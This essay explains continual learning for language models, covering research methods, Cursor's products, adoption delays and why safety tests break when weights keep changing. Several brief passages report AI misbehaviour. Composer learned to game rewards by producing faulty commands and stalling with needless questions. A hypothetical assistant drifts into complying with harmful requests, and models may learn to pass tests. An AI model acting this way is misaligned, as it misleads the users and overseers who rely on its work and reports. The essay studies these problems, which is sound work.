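In April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that the tools companies have built around language models are largely a "substitute" for continual learning. He meant prompts, skill files (saved instructions for particular kinds of task), connections to other software, and systems that search a company's documents. He thought much of this would quickly become obsolete if developers solved continual learning. This comes from gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick* (2026), an AI-generated article about a short post, which may leave out some of his reasons.

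He is probably right about instructions that exist only because a model can't remember a correction. An experienced employee doesn't need a new page of instructions each time she makes a mistake. But some of these tools have other uses. A model that had learned everything about a bank would still need to look up a customer's balance, because balances change. Companies also like being able to read a note, delete it, or keep one client's notes separate from another's, which is hard to do with knowledge stored in weights.

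How well notes work also affects the size of any jump in value. Suppose a frozen model can do 30% of the valuable work in a job, and a model that learned properly could do 90%. Moving directly from the first to the second would triple the model's value. If notes have already raised the figure to 60%, the same breakthrough would raise its value by only half. As the substitutes improve, more of the gain comes early and in small steps, unless the employer can't do without a person until the model can do close to 90% of the work.

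Notes could also speed up what remains of the jump. A company that has spent two years writing down its corrections and exceptions has inadvertently collected much of the material a model capable of learning would start from.

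## Whether models can update their weights from experience

The corrections a company writes down for a frozen model could also serve as training data. Patel thinks what a model learns at work has to end up in its weights. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for customers, and that hardly any of this work makes the models better.

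Developers already know how to change a model's weights, but they find it hard to do so repeatedly, from the small amount of feedback a job provides, without damaging the model's existing abilities.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model at Ana's support desk every evening on that day's 13 chats. The examples all come from one company's customers, so nothing in them corrects a change that helps with payroll complaints but harms the model's French. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, the small set of extra weights that Mowshowitz suggested for Patel's preferences, the score still fell by 71%.

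Mixing old training material in with the new helps, but the amount of old material grows as the model gains experience. Leading models also go through several rounds of training for different purposes, and the developer would have to mix in material from all of them.

Feedback from a job is also scarce and noisy. Suppose 70% of customers give a good rating when a chat opens with an apology, and 65% when it opens with a question. The desk would need about 1,370 ratings for each opening to detect the difference reliably. At 290 chats a month, that would take more than nine months even if every customer left a rating, so a model trained on one evening's ratings would mostly learn random variation.

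Giving each customer a different model would also take a lot of memory. Transformer cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a private copy of a model that size would take up 2 terabytes and need seven chips with 300 gigabytes of memory each. Ten thousand customers would need 70,000 chips just to hold their copies. If each customer instead had a LoRA a thousandth of that size, all 10,000 LoRAs would fit on 67 chips, and the customers could share the main model. But Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that found LoRA learns less as well as forgets less.

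### A model that teaches itself

A model often does a task well when it has a good example in its context window and badly when it doesn't. On-policy self-distillation uses this difference to train it. ("On-policy" means that the model practises on its own answers, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's output.) At Ana's desk it would work like this:

1. The software takes a customer's message and a good reply to it, perhaps one that the manager has corrected.
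2. The model answers the message without seeing the good reply. In this role it is the student.
3. The same model reads the message and the good reply together, and works out how likely it would now be to write each word of the student's answer. In this role it is the teacher.
4. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write the quantity that training reduces as

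L(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c)]

Here x is the message, c is the good reply, y is the student's answer, and π is the probability of giving that answer. E is the average over the answers the student tends to give. Suppose the student has a 60% chance of looking for a fault and a 40% chance of asking about the software version, while the teacher's chances are 10% and 90%. Then L is about 0.75. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, L falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when their probabilities match. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by swapping the student and teacher in this formula.

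The model forgets less with this method because the teacher's behaviour differs only modestly from the original model's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with an example in view. By the same kind of measure as L, the teacher's behaviour was 0.68 away from the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning moved the model 1.26 away.

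Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. Some of their questions were directly about a disaster, and others didn't name the disaster but required the model to use information about it.

| Method | Direct answers with every detail correct | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
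| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model, given the right article each time | 91% | 100% |

In the last row, a frozen model given the right article did slightly better than any of the trained models, which is a reason not to put every fact into the weights. However, a real search system would sometimes fetch the wrong article.

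The case for changing weights is stronger for skills. A different 7-billion-weight model, built to reason before answering, got 31.2% of a set of medical questions right. Self-distillation raised this to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. The training answers didn't include reasoning, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to reason less. In another test, a model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost the earlier ones.

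People learn far more than three skills over a working life, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains. The method also needs about 2.5 times as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. If this trend continues, leading models should benefit more, but it can't safely be extrapolated from 14 billion weights to a trillion.

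A bigger obstacle to using the method at work is that it requires expert examples. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed examples and ordinary user conversations to future research. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant that comes closer to this kind of learning, in which the teacher sees feedback from the task, such as an error message. It treats near-seamless continual learning as a claim made about these methods.

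The teacher's understanding limits what the student can learn. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't grasp linear algebra from textbooks in its context window, it would be a poor teacher of linear algebra. But Shenfeld and colleagues set the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's, so the teacher also changes during training. A small gain in understanding could therefore help the model get more from the textbook next time. A subject that the model couldn't follow at first would test Byrnes's argument better than another set of trivia.

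### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to store new lessons apart from old ones. They replaced one block of their model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token. When it meets a new fact, the training software ranks the slots that it used and changes only the top 500. The ranking uses the formula

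score(i) = [c(i) ÷ total lookups] × log[(B + 1) ÷ (b(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the new material used slot i, B is a number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b(i) is how many of those batches also used the slot. Suppose one slot gets 1% of the lookups but also appears in 900 of the ordinary batches. It scores about 0.001. Another gets only 0.2% of the lookups but appears in just nine of the ordinary batches, and it scores about 0.009. The software changes the second slot first, because the first probably does something general, such as handling grammar.

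Sparse updates reduced the loss of performance on general questions from 89% to 11%, while the model learned the new facts at least as well. The model also forgot less when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles. Lin and colleagues used the best training settings for each method, and sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used the same optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights.

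Most models have no memory layer, so a company can't apply this to them directly. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add such layers to a model that is already trained. It reports that the modified model learned quickly and forgot very little, whereas fine-tuning all the weights taught the model little and made it much worse at school mathematics problems.

These are the best results on forgetting among the methods here, but they come from teaching models facts. To teach each trivia fact, Lin and colleagues filled a batch of 64 examples with rewordings of the same statement. That approach works for a fact like "the standard version has no time tracking". Ana's sense that a customer wants an apology is harder to reword 64 times, and nobody can say in advance which 500 slots would hold it.

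### Models that write their own lessons

A student who rewrites a lecture as notes often learns more than one who rereads the transcript. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write study notes for itself. Their system, SEAL, has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and fine-tunes on them:

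θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT is ordinary fine-tuning, and SE is the "self-edit", what the model wrote. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of questions about a passage correctly before any update and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. After training on notes from SEAL, it answered 47% correctly, slightly more than after training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

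But when the model updated itself on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. SEAL had no protection against forgetting. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which few jobs provide. Testing each self-edit took 30–45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one at a time.

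SEAL also learned to control test-time training, in which a model changes its weights for the problem in front of it. The usual procedure starts with the examples in the prompt. Software makes variations of them, for example by rotating or reflecting a picture puzzle, and then takes some training steps of the form

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; examples)

where L is the model's error on the examples, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η is the size of the step. The model answers with θ′, and the software then normally goes back to θ.

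Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a 1-billion-weight model, which made five attempts at each of eight visual puzzles. With only the examples in its context window, the model solved none. It got 8 of the 40 attempts right with test-time training, and 29 after SEAL learned to choose the variations and training settings. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best known settings, so the puzzles were easier than the benchmark as a whole.

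Test-time training avoids lasting forgetting only because its changes to the weights are temporary. For the same reason, it isn't on-the-job learning by itself. The model at Ana's desk could adapt its weights to one difficult customer, but it would start again from its original weights with the next.

### Practising in a dream

In his June 2026 essay, Patel returns to the idea of a model that sets its own practice. In what he calls "dreaming", the model practises in simulations it has made itself. A developer can't rerun an election or a sales meeting a thousand times, and dreaming might get round this problem.

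After a customer cancels in a support chat, the model could simulate a customer with the same complaint and temper and try a thousand different replies. The training software would then reinforce the replies that kept the simulated customer from cancelling. Getting a thousand attempts from one real chat could make up for a lot of sample inefficiency.

But the thousand attempts would still contain only one chat's worth of information about real customers. Suppose the model wrongly simulates a customer who always forgives the company after a second apology. Practice would then teach the model to apologise twice, and more practice would strengthen the habit. Dreaming should therefore work best where the model can already predict what would happen, as with software, and worst where it can find out only by doing the job.

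Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, gives some practical support for this. It trains its coding agent, Composer, in simulated workspaces and says it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Simulating users introduces errors, which is one reason the company also trains Composer on what real users do.

### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning project fills in the space between a context that changes with every token and weights that never change after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, divide part of the model into a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block that updates every C tokens follows the rule

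θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − (sum of the last C corrections), if i is a multiple of C

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ, otherwise

where each correction is the change that one token suggests, multiplied by a step size. With Ana's chats of 2,000 tokens, a block with C = 500 would update four times in every chat. One with C = 20,000 would update once every ten chats, and one with C = 580,000 about once a month.

The fast blocks adapt quickly, and the slow ones preserve older knowledge. If a week of payroll complaints pushes the lesson about time tracking out of a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can help the fast one recover it. But in one version of the design, the fast blocks return to their starting values when their stretch of text ends, so updating a weight doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the lesson.

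Behrouz and colleagues built a prototype called Hope. They trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the larger one averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, against 53.4% for a conventional model of the same size. But Hope was worse than a conventional model at recalling details from a text, scoring 41.9% against 67.3% on one test.

Those tests measure what a model knows after training. To test learning afterwards, Behrouz and colleagues adapted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. In one task, the models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, which they learned in stages. The adapted models did better than in-context learning and two established methods of continual learning.

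In another task, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translate both into English. In-context learning did much worse with two languages than with one. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched in-context learning's results on each language alone. This is good evidence that updating levels of memory at different speeds reduces interference between two bodies of text, though two is again a small number.

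Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He said people still have to prepare the data, whereas a humanlike learner would collect its own data from experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results might be enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it.

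### Products that learn from their users

Some products already update a model's weights from use. Cursor's Tab feature, for example, suggests code as a programmer works, and Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next round of training. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

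If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25. They would ignore 54 suggestions instead of 75. This is an improvement, but it comes more from learning when not to make a suggestion than from writing better code.

Cursor described a similar method for its Composer model in March 2026, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on them and can release a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less.

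These effects are small, and the company reporting them sells the product. But a developer can repeat the process more than 30 times a week, and the gains would be large if each round added even 1% and none of it faded. Cursor's figures don't establish that the gains accumulate this way.

Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing good work. It produced faulty commands when an honest attempt might have been penalized, and it put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. A new employee might try this too, but a manager would probably notice. Software that turns millions of reactions into rewards can spread such a habit to every user by the next version.

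Cursor already updates Composer more often than the daily updates in Kokotajlo's sequence. But every user gets the same new version, so Composer improves at what programmers have in common and doesn't learn one company's unwritten rules. Cursor lists specialising the model for each organisation as a future step. Engram is trying to do this now, as is Trajectory, the start-up that retrains open models on its customers' feedback. Jessy Lin, who led the research on sparse memory updates, is one of Engram's founders. Engram describes its models as "always training" on its website, according to Sequoia Capital.

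### Combining what many copies learn

Patel's merged AI requires a way to combine what many copies learn into one model. The simplest is to collect all the copies' experience in one place and train a single model on it, as Cursor does. This avoids merging weights, but the developer has to see every customer's data.

In a small test of pooled learning for SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on notes about 200 passages together and compared it with models that were each updated on a single passage.

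| Material for training | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With SEAL's notes, the gain over the untrained model shrank from 14.3 points to 11.1, so the shared model kept about three-quarters of it. With GPT-4.1's notes, it kept only half. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the lessons interfered with one another. Because the passages were unrelated, the test measures how much is lost by storing many lessons together, but not the main benefit of pooling, which is that one copy's experience can help with another's work.

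Alternatively, each copy could train separately and send back only the change in its weights. The developer would combine the changes as

θ_merged = θ + λ[(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_N − θ)]

where θ is the original model, θ₁ to θ_N are the copies, and λ sets how much of each change to keep. If λ is 1/N, this is a plain average. A lesson that all the copies learned then survives in full, while one that only Ana's copy learned shrinks to a thousandth of its size among a thousand copies. With λ at 1, her lesson survives, but so does every other copy's, and changes that pull the same weight in different directions collide.

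Ilharco and colleagues tested this kind of addition on image-recognition models in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). Their best combination of eight specialist models kept, on average, about 91% of the specialists' accuracy. This is impressive for simple addition, but combining eight copies with clearly separate tasks is very different from combining a million that met slightly different versions of the same task.

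Memory slots might make merging easier, because copies that changed different slots could keep both sets of changes. But space would soon run out. If every lesson needed its own 500 slots, a million slots would hold 2,000 lessons, and a thousand support desks each making five corrections a week would fill them in about three days. Developers could build much larger tables or let related lessons share slots, but sharing brings back some of the interference that the slots were supposed to prevent.

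These results fit Patel's expectation that the gains from pooling will diminish. They also support having the shared model learn what many companies have in common, while each company keeps a small private set of weights or notes for the rest.

### A learner that never stops training

The methods so far all start with a conventional language model and try to add learning afterwards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say next rather than what would happen if it acted, and it depends on human data, which developers can't easily get more of. He wants a design that learns continually from its own actions, as animals do, with no separate training phase.

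Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue for this in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They hold that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so no amount of training lets the agent see everything or store the right response to every situation. It has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. An agent that keeps learning can use its limited capacity for its present circumstances, while a frozen one has to spread the same capacity over everything it might meet.

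A faster computer may not remove the problem, because other people will have faster computers too. At Ana's desk, for example, the software, prices and customers keep changing, partly because competitors change theirs, so even a perfect description of her job on Monday would slowly go out of date.

The argument is a good reason to want continual learning, but that learning doesn't have to happen in the weights. Notes also let a model focus on its present circumstances. And a model with a trillion weights may be large enough for the part of the world that matters in most office jobs, even if the model is tiny compared with the whole world.

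A network that trains for long enough can forget what it knew and also lose its ability to learn anything new. This problem would eventually affect the methods above. Dohare, Sutton and others demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by giving a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as two types of animal. The network got about 89% right on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler network with no hidden layers.

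Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but keeps resetting a few of its least useful units, the small elements that pass signals on to the next layer. It tracks each unit's usefulness as

uᵢ ← ηuᵢ + (1 − η) × |hᵢ| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

where hᵢ is the unit's current signal and η, a number slightly below 1, makes the score a running average. A unit that rarely sends a strong signal, or whose signal the next layer ignores, gets a low score. The software occasionally gives such a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't suddenly upset the rest of the network. With these resets, the network kept its ability to learn through thousands of tasks.

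The experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, but not whether it remembered the old ones. Resetting units could even make forgetting worse. The networks were also much smaller than a language model, which may have enough spare capacity to postpone the problem for a long time. Still, a model that updates every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates a year, and the tests of self-distillation and Hope involved only two or three lessons in a row. Those tests can't rule out a decline that takes hundreds of updates to appear.

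Dohare told Transformer that when many academics discuss continual learning, they have all AI systems in mind, including robots, which can face far more varied situations than a text-only model. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because Sutton's demands seem reasonable for a robot that has to find its way around any house but excessive for a model that works at a support desk.

### The forecasts for 2026

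Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the previous August that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

Douglas's forecast is hard to score because "satisfying" is ambiguous. He was right if it means that some commercial models improve through use, as Composer and Tab do. But if it means that a model becomes as useful as an experienced employee after working alongside someone for six months, the evidence from 2026 is against him. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* still failed more than half of its assignments in October, and Pacchiardi and colleagues still treated weight updates after release as a research topic.

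The second meaning is closer to how people in this debate use the term, so the forecast looks wrong, or at least too early. An AI company may have something better that it hasn't released, but Douglas's colleagues would have had strong commercial reasons to release it.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two, so his own forecast runs to between February 2027 and February 2028. Progress since then partly supports it. Self-distillation and sparse updates greatly reduced forgetting in small models, and Cursor can turn users' reactions into a new model within hours. A developer could plausibly combine these methods in a leading model by early 2028.

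Such a system would still need to learn from vague or mistaken feedback, work out for itself what was worth learning, and do this for one customer at a reasonable price. Karpathy has said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. Liu's list of unsolved problems suggests that some of those papers would have to address questions that research on forgetting has barely begun to study.

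## What could slow the spread of models that learn

Even if developers released a model that learns a job as well as a person does, companies would still have to adopt it. Patel and Amodei disagree about how long that would take.

Patel called slow diffusion "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects AI to spread quickly because companies hire people all the time, and a model is easier to brief and vet than a new hire. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that diffusion is a real constraint, and that it comes partly from the customers rather than the models. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

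Patel and Amodei disagree less than it may seem. Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown. He was objecting to the claim that the models are already good enough and only diffusion holds them back, which Amodei doesn't believe either. Amodei said that if his country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. They still disagree about whether adopting such a system would take months or years.

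### Immigrants and steam engines

Byrnes argues that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and compares AI with them. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay, compares AI with machines instead. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It took more than fifty years for factories to use engines widely, and about a hundred for engines to drive ships and trains. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because somebody still had to get goods from the station to the farm. The essay tentatively predicts that the transition to AI will take decades.

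Much of that delay supports Patel, though. Newcomen's engine burned too much fuel, weighed too much and couldn't turn a wheel smoothly, so it couldn't do what most buyers needed. Electric motors are a better example of slow diffusion. Working motors existed in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factories. Swapping one big steam engine for one big motor didn't achieve much. Owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the whole floor.

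A commenter on the essay replied that an educated, enterprising immigrant can fit in within years, months or even weeks, because immigrants look for openings themselves, while a motor can't redesign the factory around it. Another commenter doubted that the typical immigrant settles in so fast, since doing odd jobs is very different from running an important desk at a bank.

The comparison also assumes that a model can work on its own initiative as well as learn. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and picking up new skills. A model that learned from every correction but waited for instructions would be more like a good trainee, and somebody would still have to find work for it. Some delays also have nothing to do with ability. For example, a skilled surgeon who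 moves abroad usually needs a new licence before operating.

In a comment on the same essay, someone who runs a website argued that a tool spreads slowly if it helps workers but can spread instantly if it replaces them. The commenter had been asking artists about decorative initial letters, and gave up on the artists the same night that image generators became good enough. But only one person had to decide, and an ugly letter would have done almost no harm.

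### What a quick learner would still have to wait for

Amodei's main example is Claude Code, which a developer can set up very easily. He told Patel that individual programmers and young start-ups adopt such products many months before, say, a large company that sells food. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product. Executives who don't follow AI closely have to decide whether it is worth $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels below them, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

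This is good evidence of delays that a better model wouldn't automatically remove, since Amodei would like customers to buy faster and the product already works. But he also said that big companies adopted Claude Code faster than Anthropic's ordinary programming interface, and that some shortened their usual purchasing process because Claude Code was so productive. So the length of the delay depends partly on how much the customer wants the product, as Patel would expect.

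A model that learned on the job would spare a company most of the work of training it, setting it up and adapting it to local practice. It could also change the company's other software to work with it. Amodei mentions old programs that check code before release, which a company may have to rewrite before it can use an AI agent. He says the model can do the rewriting, but someone has to tell it to.

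It couldn't approve its own contract or give itself access to customers' accounts. The invented figures below show how much this might matter at a company like Ana's if each step had to wait for the one before.

| Step | Model that doesn't learn | Model that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | 3 months | 3 months |
| Security review | 2 months | 2 months |
| Agreeing on the budget | 3 months | 3 months |
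| Connecting and rewriting software | 4 months | 1 month |
| Adapting to local practice | 6 months | 1 month |
| Waiting to see whether customers renew | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 24 months | 16 months |

The model learns local practice six times as fast, but the company saves only a third of the time. An eager company could shorten the reviews or run several steps at once. The six months of waiting are harder to shorten, because the company can't find out in March whether customers will renew in September, however fast the model learns.

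Liability may become harder to assign when a model learns on the job. Suppose a company's model wrongly promises a customer a refund. If the model's weights never change, the company can ask whether the vendor sold a faulty product or its own staff gave bad instructions. If the model has been learning on the job for six months, the mistake might come from its original training, a manager's careless correction, or both. A cautious legal department would want the contract to specify who pays in each case.

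Medicine has the longest delays of this kind. Amodei notes that it took about a year and a half to get the Covid vaccine to everyone after scientists had developed it. He adds that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about fifty years after a vaccine became available. A drug that AI discovered in an afternoon would still have to be manufactured and approved. He calls medicine the most difficult case and expects most of the economy to move faster.

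### How long it might take to earn trillions

Amodei was less certain about when his "country of geniuses" would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue than about when it would arrive. He said the lag could be one or two years, or at a stretch five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long.

Whether there is a jump depends on whether these models take one year or five to spread. Suppose the country of geniuses had arrived at the end of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were together taking in about $131 billion a year, and revenue then rose about 15-fold, to $2 trillion. If revenue had been doubling every year, a rise of that size in one year would equal nearly four years' growth. Over two years, revenue would have to rise 3.9-fold a year, or about two years' growth in each. Over five years, it would rise only 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than the trend. If revenue had instead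 been growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has been, even a 15-fold rise in one year would hardly stand out.

Delays, like the thresholds for different jobs, make growth gradual only if they vary. If every company needed 16 months, all the revenue would arrive together after 16 months. Amodei's contrast between start-ups and the food company suggests that the delays do vary.

Uncertainty about adoption can slow adoption, because AI companies have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion. Another two years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic would have to commit about $5 trillion over five years to buy enough computing power for this, and would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion instead. He therefore had to plan for hundreds of billions.

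If a model that learns arrived in 2027 and customers all wanted it immediately, Anthropic might not have enough computers to serve them. This worry is realistic because Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, more than the $68 billion or so that steady tenfold growth would have produced by then.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before a release, developers run a model through benchmarks, try to provoke it into bad behaviour, and publish the results in a model card. As part of alignment, they also use reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a lecture first given at a 2025 conference, the AI researcher Chan (2026) points out that these methods rely on the model staying the same. Once its weights change, the results may no longer hold, and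 both the tests and the alignment training cost too much to repeat continually. Chan warns that this could hold back deployment.

Ordinary fine-tuning already causes the kind of damage she has in mind. In her slides, she cites research which found that training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. She also credits the researcher Jack Morris with turning GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages. Training one trait can also change another that nobody was watching. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a harmless example, in which developers rewarded a model for having a "nerdy" personality and it began to bring up goblins more often.

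A model could also become less safe without anyone attacking it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. It sometimes refuses requests about security flaws, and users object. Most of them have legitimate reasons for asking, so the assistant learns to comply more often, including with the few who have no legitimate reason.

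Small changes like this are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of dangerous requests at release, and each daily update lowers this by a tenth of a percentage point. A test with 1,000 requests couldn't reliably distinguish one day's version from the next, because chance would move the result by more than a tenth of a point. After 180 days, though, the assistant would refuse only 81%. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline within a few weeks. One of Oxford Martin AIGI's proposals takes this approach, requiring new tests whenever a model drifts too far from the version that passed.

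How much testing would slow the spread of these models depends mostly on how many versions there are. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. A developer with one shared model could instead collect what it learns, freeze a new version each week and test it before release. If a round of tests cost $10,000 (an invented figure), weekly testing would cost $520,000 a year, a trivial amount for a large AI company. If 10,000 customers each had a private version tested weekly, the total would be $5.2 billion a year. Each customer's share would be $520,000, nearly nine times the $60,000 salary of the employee whom the model might replace.

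Private weights would therefore need much cheaper tests or much rarer updates. Chan suggests some cheaper checks. Small programs called probes can read a model's internal signals while it works and flag harmful requests about as well as a separate language model would, at a fraction of the cost. Testers can also check that certain behavior stays constant. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even after the laws change. But according to her slides, nobody had yet applied these methods to models that learn continually, and she doubts they would be enough.

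Another difficulty is that a model tested repeatedly may learn from the tests and become good at passing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues would switch off the model's learning during each test, which seems to be enough as long as the results don't end up in later training. They also want to run copies through long periods of simulated work before release, and to train monitors that predict how a customer's copy will develop. They admit that these predictions could fail, as long-range weather forecasts do, if tiny differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour.

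Saved notes don't avoid the problem completely, since Pacchiardi and colleagues include them among the things that can change a system's behaviour after its tests. But a company can delete a bad note, whereas Oxford Martin AIGI says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This gives employers a reason to prefer a shared, tested model with private notes, even if updating the model's weights would teach it more.

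All this slows adoption only if somebody insists on the tests. Companies already use models with memory, and Cursor can release a retrained model every five hours. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that developers' precautions are voluntary and leave the task of connecting them with regulation to later work. Oxford Martin AIGI argues that current rules, including the European Union's AI Act, assume that developing a system is clearly separate from deploying it.

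The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows a high-risk system to keep learning after sale without a new assessment if the supplier specified the changes in advance and documented them. This suits a system that adjusts itself within known limits, but it helps less with a model meant to learn on the job, because the supplier can't list beforehand what it will learn.

The strictest response would be to forbid this kind of learning. In February 2026, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that fixed weights have made alignment easier, because all the copies of a model in use are like the same person. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, doubted it was necessary, and wondered whether people might keep AI safe by avoiding it. He remained very sceptical of international treaties, but thought one that ruled out a particular path at least didn't seem hopeless from the start.

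Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway. A company that held back alone would risk losing customers to rivals that didn't, so Amodei's suggestion would probably need the backing of a treaty or a law.

### Lessons that customers won't share

Patel's merged model would also have to learn from work that its customers want to keep secret. This might not matter much at Ana's support desk, because nobody would mind if other companies that sell the same software used the lesson about the standard version. But suppose a law firm's copy learns that one client is preparing to buy a competitor. If that went into the shared weights, another firm's copy might reveal it, and the developer couldn't simply delete it afterwards. Some firms have to keep one client's affairs from staff who work for another, so they couldn't freely pool lessons even among their own copies.

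Skill can be sensitive too. An investment firm whose copy became unusually good at pricing a certain kind of bond would not want its rivals to have the same ability a week later, because the firm would have paid for the mistakes the copy learned from. People also take know-how from one employer to the next, but they move one at a time, and employers try to limit even that with contracts.

The faster the gains from pooling diminish, the less such refusals slow learning. Suppose a model has a million copies at work, but customers let only 1% of them, or 10,000, share lessons. If learning speed were proportional to the number of copies, the model would learn a hundred times more slowly. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.2, the share of spoiled projects would rise only from 1% to about 2.5%. If Patel is right that the millionth copy adds little, confidentiality would not slow learning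 much.

This assumes that the 1% are typical. Hospitals, banks and law firms would probably be among the most reluctant to share, and much of the best-paid work happens there. A model that learned mainly from support desks and online shops could have a great deal of experience but little or none in hospital work.

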